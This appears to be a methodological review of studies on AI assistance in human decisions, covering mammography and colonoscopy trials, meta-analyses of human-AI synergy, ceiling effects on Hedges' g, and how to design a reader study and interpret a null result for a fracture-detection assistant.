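Whether AI-assisted reading counts as non-inferior depends on the margin, which sets how much extra harm is acceptable in return for the reduced workload. In a programme that screens a million women, standard reading would leave about 1,760 interval cancers, and a 20% margin would allow about 350 more. The MASAI trial at least used a margin defined as a share of interval cancers, since a margin of one percentage point of the women screened would have allowed 10,000 more.

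*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports a much larger study, covering 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it. The AI marked some scans as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear a scan it had classified as suspicious.

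Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a rise of 17.6% after adjustment (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The increase in cancers found is smaller than the 29% in MASAI, but the two results are compatible. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study did not report data on interval cancers, so we cannot tell from it whether the extra detections prevented any.

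### Does using AI change the unaided baseline?

Doctors who get used to AI might look less carefully when it isn't there, but trials that compare people with and without AI usually treat unaided skill as fixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this possible effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres where 19 experienced doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days.

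| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Nobody knows how many patients in each period had adenomas, so a drop in detection isn't necessarily a drop in skill. In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, treated it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in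 three months, and said tiredness might explain the fall because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods.

The figures for colonoscopies with AI partly support the doubters. Randomized trials have generally found that AI increases adenoma detection, yet doctors using it in the second period found fewer adenomas than they had unaided in the first. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, but so would a general decline in how carefully doctors looked, so the study can't settle the question.

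These results show that the choice of baseline can reverse AI's apparent effect. AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with those from before AI was introduced. A trial that started after the doctors had got used to AI would allow only the first comparison. Researchers could separate a loss of skill from a change in patients by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all unaided.

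Assistance could also have lasting benefits. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. If seeing the scores taught the judge which facts about a person predict trouble, the judge's decisions without the scores would have improved too, and the trial would not have measured that benefit.

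## Meta-analyses of human-AI experiments

Most single experiments on AI assistance are too small to show how its benefit depends on people's unaided accuracy, but a meta-analysis might. Vaccaro and colleagues published the first large one in 2024. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, and found 106 experiments in 74 papers.

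These experiments measured different things, including accuracy, error and the quality of written work. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score with AI − average score in the comparison condition) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate effects. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point gain gives a g of about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

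### Two syntheses, two years apart

AutoAnalysis, the continually updated successor to the 2024 synthesis, covers only generative AI, while the experiments in the 2024 synthesis mostly used other kinds. The two share almost no studies. This table compares the 2024 results with the October 2026 results from AutoAnalysis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
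| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over people alone (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Gain over the better of people and AI (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

In both syntheses, AI improved people's performance on average, but people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This pattern is fairly convincing because it holds across different studies and kinds of AI.

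The sizes of the gains are less certain. In both syntheses, gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments. This would happen if researchers tended not to publish small studies with disappointing results, so the average gains may be too high.

AutoAnalysis also depends on AI agents to find papers and extract their numbers. A second AI agent checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with mistakes in up to 10% of papers.

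### People who outperform the AI

The 2024 results depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone.

| | AI better alone (249 effect sizes) | People better alone (121 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over people alone (g) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Gain over the better of the two (g) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

In the bottom row, the left column compares people using AI with the AI alone, while the right column compares them with people alone. The row therefore doesn't establish that AI works best with people who are better than it is. Because the right column's baseline is people alone, its two figures measure the same gain, and differ only because they come from separate statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only the 121 effect sizes in that column, both figures were 0.39.

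The top row compares people using AI with people working alone. By that measure, people who outperformed the AI still gained from using it, but only about half as much as people whom the AI outperformed.

People who outperformed the AI did not gain from its help in every experiment. In the separate analysis, the true effects for this group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 around their average of 0.39. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI worsened performance in more than a quarter of these comparisons. A hospital whose doctors outperform an AI therefore can't assume the AI will help them.

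Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to trust it. They cite the bird task of Cabrera and colleagues, in which people scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. The satellite task from the same experiment fits this explanation less well, because people outperformed the AI by even more but did not gain significantly from its help.

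In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people gained more when the AI was stronger than they were (p = 0.007). This time, however, the gain over people alone was clear only when the AI was stronger.

The syntheses therefore agree that a stronger AI helps people more, but differ on whether a weaker AI helps at all. The newer result doesn't establish that a weaker AI gives no benefit. The p-value of 0.007 is for the difference between the two groups, not for the gain among people who outperformed the AI. Only 54 experiments in AutoAnalysis reported a score for the AI alone, and people outperformed the AI in only some of those. The syntheses also cover different mixes of tasks, so generative AI may not be the reason their results differ.

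### Feedback and learning

Participants may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers from the 2024 synthesis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

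The researchers estimated synergy, the gain over the better of people and AI, with and without feedback.

| | With feedback (g) | Without feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The evidence that feedback matters is weak overall (Bayes factor 2.4) but stronger among studies with explanations (Bayes factor 21). This may mean that explanations help only if people can find out which ones to believe. But only 24 effect sizes come from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways that raised synergy.

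Feedback may also teach accurate people slowly. If a person and an AI are each 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on only about three of 30 yes-or-no questions, which gives the person few chances to learn whose answer to prefer. An experiment of typical length could therefore find no benefit from feedback even if more feedback would have helped. Berger and colleagues also warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A radiologist, for example, may not discover a missed cancer for two years.

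### Outperforming the AI is not the same as being near the ceiling

Both syntheses record whether people or the AI did better alone, but headroom depends on how accurate people are without AI. Someone who scores 55% and works with a 50% AI falls into the same group as someone who scores 99% and works with a 98% AI, even though the first person has much more headroom. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time changes groups if the hospital replaces a 94% AI with a 96% one, although the radiologist's headroom stays the same.

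The two baselines are probably related, because accurate people are more likely to outperform an AI. People who outperformed the AI could therefore have gained less because they had fewer errors to correct, because the AI was weaker, or both. The meta-analyses can't separate these explanations.

Some medical meta-analyses group clinicians by training, which comes closer to an absolute measure of baseline accuracy. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) found that dermatologists were the most accurate, followed by residents, then clinicians from other fields. But training is only a rough guide to accuracy, and the clinicians as a whole were well below perfect accuracy without AI. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%.

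### How Hedges' g behaves near a ceiling

As accuracy approaches 100%, the standard deviation of participants' scores usually shrinks. Because g is the gain divided by the standard deviation, a tiny gain in points can then produce a sizable g. Here are two invented experiments with large groups.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 97% |
| Accuracy with AI | 66% | 98% |
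| Standard deviation between participants | 12 points | 2 points |
| Hedges' g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain in points | 6 | 1 |
| Share of errors removed | 15% | 33% |

A meta-analysis would record a g of 0.5 for both groups. Readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that the novices gained six times as many points as the experts, or that the experts eliminated more than twice as large a share of their errors.

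A ceiling can also make g smaller. Suppose everyone in an experiment is equally able, each person answers 30 questions, and the AI halves their errors. The scores then vary only by chance, and g is about 2.0 if unaided accuracy is 70%, 0.7 if it is 95%, and 0.3 if it is 99%. With 300 questions, each figure would be about three times as large, because scores vary less on longer tests. The experiments in the 2024 synthesis used from 15 to 500 images, so some of the variation in g may reflect the length of the test.

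Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, that standardized differences such as g are appropriate only if standard deviations differ between studies because the studies used different measurement scales. They are not appropriate if people vary more in one study than in another, or if one test is more reliable. Accuracy near a ceiling violates this assumption because the standard deviation shrinks even when every study measures accuracy in the same way.

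The chapter also gives a quick check for lopsided scores, which can make analyses of small studies misleading. The check subtracts the average from the highest possible score and divides the difference by the standard deviation. A result below 2 suggests a lopsided distribution. The result is 3.3 for the invented novices when they work alone and 1.5 for the experts.

Meta-analysts can pool accuracy studies using ratios of risks or odds instead of Hedges' g. Deeks and colleagues generally recommend these ratios for yes-or-no outcomes because they tend to be more consistent between studies than differences in percentage points. A meta-analyst could then convert the pooled ratio into errors avoided at a particular hospital's baseline error rate.

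### A pattern that chance can create

Regression to the mean, which can make AI seem to help weak readers and harm strong ones, can also bias a meta-analysis. Researchers use people's unaided score to group the experiments, and they subtract the same score to calculate the gain from AI.

A meta-analysis can find that people gain more from AI when it appears more accurate than they are, even if seeing its answers makes no difference. This would happen if people and the AI were both truly 90% accurate in many experiments, each comparing 30 people working alone with another 30 working with the AI. The unaided group would score above 90% in about half of the experiments. In those, people would appear to be better than the AI, and the AI would appear to lower their performance by about 0.15 standard deviations. In the others, the AI would appear to be better and to raise people's performance by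 the same amount. The meta-analysis would then show a difference in g of about 0.29 between the two sets of experiments.

The difference in the 2024 synthesis was 0.34 (0.74 against 0.40). Chance probably explains much less of it than this example suggests, because chance rarely changes whether people or the AI score higher when their performance differs greatly. This artefact also cannot explain why people who outperformed the AI still gained, since it makes their gain look smaller than it is.

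### A meta-regression on absolute baseline

A meta-regression tests whether features of studies predict their results. To find out whether people near the ceiling benefit less, researchers could fit this model to studies of accuracy:

gain = β₀ + β₁ × people's accuracy alone + β₂ × AI's accuracy alone + study

All accuracies are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right. The gain is people's log-odds with the AI minus their log-odds without it. β₁ measures how the gain changes as people become more accurate while the AI's accuracy stays the same, and "study" covers the remaining differences between experiments.

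If only the gap between people and the AI matters, β₁ and β₂ will be equal in size and opposite in sign. An AI with 90% accuracy has three times the odds of being right that a person with 75% accuracy has, and the ratio is the same for an AI with 98.3% accuracy and a person with 95%. If only the gap matters, assistance should raise both people's odds by the same factor. If it raises the more accurate person's odds by less, the high baseline itself reduces the benefit on this scale.

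The model has to allow for luck in the unaided scores. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a treatment works better for sicker patients. They use control risk regression, which treats the rate of bad outcomes in the untreated group as a measure of how ill patients are. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* (2021) compares ways to correct for error in that rate. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (2025) considers other features of studies alongside the rate, as this model would do with the AI's accuracy.

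The correction matters most when accuracy is close to 100%. If the answers are independent, a score of 35 out of 50 has a standard error of 0.31 in log-odds, while a score of 48 out of 50 has one of 0.72. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. The usual remedy is to add half an error to the counts, but according to Deeks and colleagues this tends to bias estimates towards no difference. Modelling the raw counts of right and wrong answers would avoid this problem.

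Researchers could start with existing data. Of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis, 315 come from decision tasks scored by accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues have plotted the human and AI accuracy for each. A better analysis would use every participant's answer to every case, which would also show how many errors the AI corrected and how many it caused. But researchers often don't publish these records. Singh and colleagues found them in none of the lung-nodule studies they pooled.

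The analysis should also count different kinds of error separately where possible. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 synthesis, one reviewer argued that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to guard against rare failures, which average performance doesn't capture. For example, an assistant could leave accuracy at 99% but change which patients are affected by the errors.

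Even a well-fitted model would compare different people doing different tasks, so it couldn't prove that a high baseline causes a smaller benefit. It would also need enough studies of people whose unaided accuracy is near the maximum, some with a stronger AI and some with a weaker one. Such studies may be scarce, because experimenters often choose difficult tasks to leave room for improvement.

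## Designing a study and reading a null result when people already do well

Suppose a group of hospitals is thinking of buying an AI assistant that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. The hospitals' radiologists are already right about 95% of the time. The hospitals can spare 20 of them to read 50 X-rays each, first alone and then with the AI's answer.

### From the purchase to the sample size

The hospitals should start with the decision the study has to inform, which is whether to pay for the assistant. They read 40,000 wrist X-rays a year, so at 95% accuracy they make about 2,000 mistakes. Suppose the managers agree that the assistant would be worth its price if it prevented at least 400 of them. The smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy is then one percentage point, which would prevent a fifth of the errors. The managers need to set this threshold before they see any results, because afterwards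 it is too easy to pick a figure that suits them.

The 95% accuracy figure comes from a pilot in which five radiologists read 20 X-rays each and got 95 of the 100 right. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 98%, so the pilot doesn't settle how much accuracy could improve. If true accuracy is 98%, a one-point gain would mean removing half of all errors.

The hospitals can also run the AI on archived X-rays and compare its answers with the original readings and the confirmed diagnoses. Suppose that in every 1,000 readings the radiologist was right 950 times and the AI 940 times. They disagreed 70 times, and in those cases the radiologist was right 40 times and the AI 30 times. A radiologist who knew only this should never switch to the AI's answer, because the radiologist is more often right when they disagree.

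But the AI also reports its confidence. It was highly confident in 25 of the 70 disagreements, and right in 20 of those. A radiologist who switched only in those 25 cases would correct 20 errors and introduce 5 new ones, a net gain of 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 points. That is the most this AI can add, even if the task has five points of headroom.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a general method for this calculation. They train one model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus the AI's output. The most the AI could add is the difference between the scores an ideal decision-maker would get with each model. In their online experiment, people gained more from an AI that had more to add. If the figure calculated from the archive had been below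 one point, the hospitals could have cancelled the study.

Simulation is the most flexible way to estimate statistical power. Researchers generate thousands of simulated datasets in which the AI has a chosen effect and people and cases vary as they did in the pilot. They run the planned analysis on each dataset and count how often it detects the effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) set its target of 400 participants this way. It also allowed for exclusions, which left 420 of the 486 people who finished the study.

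The variance formula for reader studies gives a quick approximation for a simple design. Suppose the AI's effect has a standard deviation of 1 point between radiologists and 6 points between X-rays, and the remaining variation in a single reading is 18 points. These figures fit an assistant that changes whether the answer is right in 3 or 4 of every 100 readings.

| Design | X-rays needed | Readings in each condition | Minimum detectable effect |
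|---|---|---|---|
| 20 radiologists, same 50 X-rays | 50 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 40 radiologists, same 50 X-rays | 50 | 2,000 | 2.7 points |
| 20 radiologists, same 100 X-rays | 100 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 20 radiologists, 50 different X-rays each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 40 radiologists, 88 different X-rays each | 3,520 | 3,520 | 1.0 point |

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose that any design should at least have enough power to tell an ideal decision-maker who has the advice from one who doesn't. The original plan falls far short of this standard because its minimum detectable effect is 2.9 points, nearly twice the gain that perfect use of the AI could achieve.

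Doubling the number of radiologists barely helps, because they would all be reading the same 50 X-rays. Even with an unlimited number of radiologists, the minimum detectable effect would fall only to about 2.4 points. Doubling the number of X-rays helps more. The most efficient change is to give each radiologist a different set, which takes no extra reading time. However, someone then has to confirm the diagnosis on 1,000 X-rays instead of 50, and radiologists become harder to compare with one another.

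### Harder cases, less time and more AI errors

Experimenters can also make room for improvement by making the task harder. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Who Goes First?*, where 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. To raise statistical power, the researchers favoured X-rays on which an earlier panel had disagreed most.

Using harder X-rays also makes the answer key less reliable. The key counted a finding as present if at least half of the panel had reported it, and a majority vote is least trustworthy where the panel is most divided. Some of the extra "errors" may therefore be errors in the key. Even with harder X-rays, a participant who changed no answers would have scored about 93%, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present and every answer was set to "no" at the start.

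Hard cases also exaggerate the benefit, as they did in the stroke study. Researchers can correct for this if they know how common each kind of case is in practice:

gain in practice = sum over kinds of case of (share in practice × gain on that kind)

Suppose a tenth of the hospitals' X-rays are hard, but the study uses half hard and half ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary X-rays | Hard X-rays | Study mix (half hard) | Hospital mix (a tenth hard) |
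|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 98.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 97.8% | 78.0% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Gain in points | −0.2 | +10.0 | +4.9 | +0.8 |

The gain shrinks from 4.9 points in the study to 0.8 at work, slightly too small to justify the purchase. The loss of 0.2 points on ordinary X-rays cancels almost a fifth of the benefit at work, though it looks trivial in the study.

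Including some extra hard cases makes the reweighted estimate more precise, but including too many makes it less precise. Suppose the AI changes whether the answer is right in 20% of hard readings and 1.5% of ordinary ones. If readings are independent, the best share of hard cases is about 30%. A study with that share would need 28% fewer readings than one with the hospitals' mix to reach the same precision. A study with 80% hard cases would need nearly twice as many readings as one with the hospitals' mix, because it would include too few of the ordinary X-rays that make up nine-tenths of the work. The researchers should also have outsiders judge which X-rays are hard. If they identify hard X-rays by the participants' own mistakes in the study, regression to the mean will make the AI seem to help on those X-rays.

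Time limits are harder to defend. They cause hurried mistakes on all kinds of cases, and reweighting the results can't recover the mistakes people would make at their normal pace. A limit makes sense if the job has one, as in a busy emergency department.

The third method is to include extra cases that the AI gets wrong. Bogani and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 80% in both of their studies. That was close to the sparrow model's real accuracy of 81.4%, but the email model was right on 92.3% of its test emails. In the email study, people who saw the features behind the AI's answer scored two points higher than people who saw only the answer. This advantage came from the emails the AI got wrong. If the results are reweighted to match the model's real accuracy, those emails count for much less, and both groups score roughly 85%. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI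 the same way, which can't be checked by reweighting.

### Asking for a first judgement

The hospitals plan to have radiologists answer before they see the AI's advice, so the researchers can count corrections and harms. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this "judge-advisor" design and also asks participants to rate their confidence before and after the advice.

But asking for a first judgement changes how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues randomly assigned their radiologists to see the AI's output either at once or after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Both groups took about the same time. With only 19 participants, the size of these differences is uncertain, but a first-judgement study may not predict the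 results for a hospital that plans to show the AI's answer immediately.

Separate groups avoid this problem, since the unaided group never sees the AI and the other group sees it as it would at work. But the researchers then observe only the net change, as in a field trial. They can recover much of the missing detail by recording what the AI would have told the unaided group and splitting the results by whether it was right. If advice only pulls people towards the AI's answer, the difference between the groups reflects corrections on cases the AI gets right and harms on cases it gets wrong.

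Using separate groups also removes the comparison of each person with themselves, which a study of 20 experts can hardly do without. A reasonable compromise is to ask most participants for a first judgement before showing them the advice, and to show a smaller group the advice immediately as a check.

A further complication is that people change as they get used to an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects, which these invented accuracies after some months illustrate:

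| Radiologists who | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| have never had the AI | 95.0% |
| get it today for the first time | 96.5% |
| have had it all along | 95.5% |
| had it until today, when it was taken away | 94.0% |

The immediate effect is +1.5 points, the difference between the first two rows. The habituation effect, the change from first-time use to long use, is −1.0. Their sum is the global effect, +0.5, which is what a hospital gets if it installs the AI permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between the last row and the first, −1.0. The Polish colonoscopy study was an attempt to estimate this effect without random assignment.

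A one-day study measures something close to the immediate effect. Randomizing case by case over several months can bias the result, because the AI has already changed the habits of the people handling the "unaided" cases. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people always have the AI, some never have it, and others start or stop at staggered times. With 20 radiologists, each group would be tiny, so the design is better suited to a trial across many hospitals.

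### Outcomes other than accuracy

If accuracy can rise by only a point or two, the main benefit may be something else, such as saving time. Saving ten seconds per X-ray would free about 111 hours a year in these hospitals. The hospitals could test whether the assistant saves time while passing a non-inferiority test on accuracy.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose the hospitals consider a missed fracture as bad as ten false alarms. An assistant that finds five more fractures and raises ten more false alarms per 1,000 X-rays lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, but reduces total harm by the equivalent of 40 false alarms. The hospitals should agree on these weights in advance and tell the radiologists, who otherwise have to guess which mistake is worse.

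Another option is to ask for probabilities, which can reveal an effect that yes-or-no answers hide. A radiologist who moves from 70% to 95% sure of a correct diagnosis gets the same accuracy score, but their squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0025. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. People with an AI gave probability estimates that scored better than those of people alone, but their yes-or-no predictions scored about the same. Better calibration is worth paying for only if doctors use the stated confidence, for example to decide whether to order another scan.

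### When the AI fails

A more serious worry is what happens when the AI is wrong about something people would have got right. Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing to measure this. The method deliberately varies the quality of the AI's output and reports results separately for good, mediocre and bad output. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they describe their *npj Digital Medicine* study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

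Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. The scale ran from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't. They worked either without AI or with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

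Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy alone, and its misleading predictions on those cases led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

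These percentages describe scores on a concern scale, not diagnostic errors, and they come from the extremes of ten cases. If every prediction had one of those two effects, about +60% or −110%, the AI would lower average performance once more than about a third of its predictions were misleading. We can't tell from the study how often predictions would be misleading in a real ward. With only 12 licensed nurses, it also provides little evidence about experts. But it shows why the hospitals shouldn't rely on an average. At 94% accuracy, their AI will be wrong on about three X-rays in 50, too few to learn how radiologists respond to its mistakes. They should add a set of X-rays that the AI gets wrong and report those results separately.

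### What participants need to know

When people follow bad advice, researchers often call it bias or over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is fair only if the participants had enough information to work out the best response. Participants need to know which answers they can give and how the researchers will score those answers. They also need to know either how likely each outcome is given what they see, or enough about the cases and the AI to work that out. In a sample of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

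With that information, a researcher can start to ask which mistakes people make, since each would need a different remedy. A radiologist might misunderstand the task, misjudge how common fractures are in the study, misread the AI's confidence display, adjust their belief too much or too little, or choose an answer that doesn't fit that belief.

The requirement creates a problem for studies with extra AI errors. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers had often told participants the AI's accuracy on other cases, which differed from its accuracy on the cases they saw. Cabrera and colleagues also overstated their AI's accuracy, so they were partly responsible if participants followed it too often.

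If the hospitals warn radiologists that a set contains many AI errors, they will probably be more watchful than they are at work. Without a warning, the hospitals can't blame the radiologists for trusting the AI. Whether to warn them depends on what the hospitals want to learn. To decide whether to buy the AI, the hospitals need to know only whether it improves decisions. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show this even when participants lack the information to do their best. To learn whether radiologists misuse the AI, the hospitals have to tell them how reliable it is.

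### Four readings of a null result

Suppose the hospitals run the study at its original size anyway, with the same 50 X-rays for all 20 radiologists.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 936 | 14 | 950 |
| Wrong alone | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 954 | 46 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +2.6. The assistant might therefore do anything from causing about 700 more mistakes a year to preventing about 1,000. The interval is this wide because the changed answers were concentrated in a few X-rays. All 14 spoiled answers came from the three X-rays that the AI got wrong (3, 6 and 5 of them), and the 18 corrections came from nine others (4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1). Treating every reading as independent would ignore this and give an interval that is too narrow, from −0.7 to +1.5.

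Any of four explanations, or a mixture, could lie behind a null result like this one.

| Reading | Pattern in the data | In this study |
|---|---|---|
| No headroom | Even the best use of the advice would hardly improve on people alone | No. The best use would have gained 1.5 points |
| Too little power | The interval contains both zero and the smallest gain worth having | Yes. It contains zero and +1 |
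| Advice ignored | People rarely switch when the AI disagrees | No. They switched in 32 of 70 disagreements |
| Corrections cancelled by harms | People switch often, with similar numbers of corrections and harms | Probably, with 18 and 14 |

A null result doesn't show whether people had room to improve, so researchers have to calculate how well they could have done with the AI's help. Guo and colleagues (2024) compare people with two benchmarks. One is the better of people alone and the AI alone. The other is an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the ideal decision-maker barely beat the AI alone, so participants could hardly have done better than the AI, however well they used its advice.

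A study has too little power if its interval for the effect includes a gain large enough to change the decision. In the extreme case, it couldn't have detected the effect of even a perfect assistant. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment on AI agents instead of people, includes one setting where the typical error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38. Removing the error entirely might have gone undetected, so the researchers call that null result uninformative. In a harder setting, the typical error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.36, and they treat the null result as informative.

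The AI may still be good if people ignored its advice. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result can mean the tool delivers its help poorly. In a study with separate groups, researchers can't see whether anyone changed their answer because of the advice. They can check whether decisions matched the advice more often among people who saw it than among people who didn't, as was done in the Wisconsin court study.

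*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), which also tested AI agents, shows the difference between effects that cancel out and a lack of room to improve. The agents worked with and without warnings about faulty data. In one test, they completed 35 of 50 tasks either way, but the warnings rescued nine tasks and spoiled nine others. In another, they completed 25 of 32 tasks either way, and 23 tasks succeeded in both conditions, which left little to rescue.

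In the hospitals' study, the radiologists' correction rate was 36% and their harm rate 1.5%. The ratio of about 24 is only slightly above the 19 needed to break even at this baseline. Suppose the 70 disagreements split by confidence as they did in the archive. The framework of Guo and colleagues then shows where the rest of the possible benefit went:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 95.0% |
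| Radiologists with AI | 95.4% |
| Ideal decision-maker who switches as often as they did | 96.1% |
| Ideal decision-maker who switches as often as is best | 96.5% |

An ideal decision-maker would have switched 25 times, whenever the AI was highly confident. The radiologists switched 32 times and lost 0.4 points by switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lost the other 0.7 points by switching on the wrong X-rays, which is discrimination loss. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less would therefore address the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people accepted the AI's answers to law-school admission questions too often but lost far more by accepting the wrong ones.

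This suggests having the assistant give advice only when it is highly confident, which would keep 20 of the 30 chances to correct a mistake and remove 35 of the 40 chances to spoil a right answer. The hospitals would need to test that version on a much larger set of new X-rays, because the AI was wrong on only three X-rays in this study, too few to learn much about the mistakes it makes when highly confident.

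### A reporting checklist

A report on AI assistance for people who already do well should give:

- the decision the study was meant to inform and the smallest gain worth having, both fixed in advance
- accuracy for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, plus the best score anyone could have reached with the advice
- how the researchers chose the cases, with results for the study's mix and for the mix in practice
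- what participants knew about the AI's accuracy, the cases and the scoring
- the number of people, the number of cases and the number of cases the AI got wrong
- counts of corrections and harms or, with separate groups, results split by whether the AI was right
- time taken, severe errors and performance when the AI fails, each reported separately
- an interval that allows for differences between people and between cases
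- the minimum detectable effect beside every null result. Panthi and Abdelfattah do this for their own nulls, one of which they call consistent with any effect below about 23 points. For three others, with a minimum detectable effect of about 18 points, they describe the results as "bounding rather than establishing equivalence".
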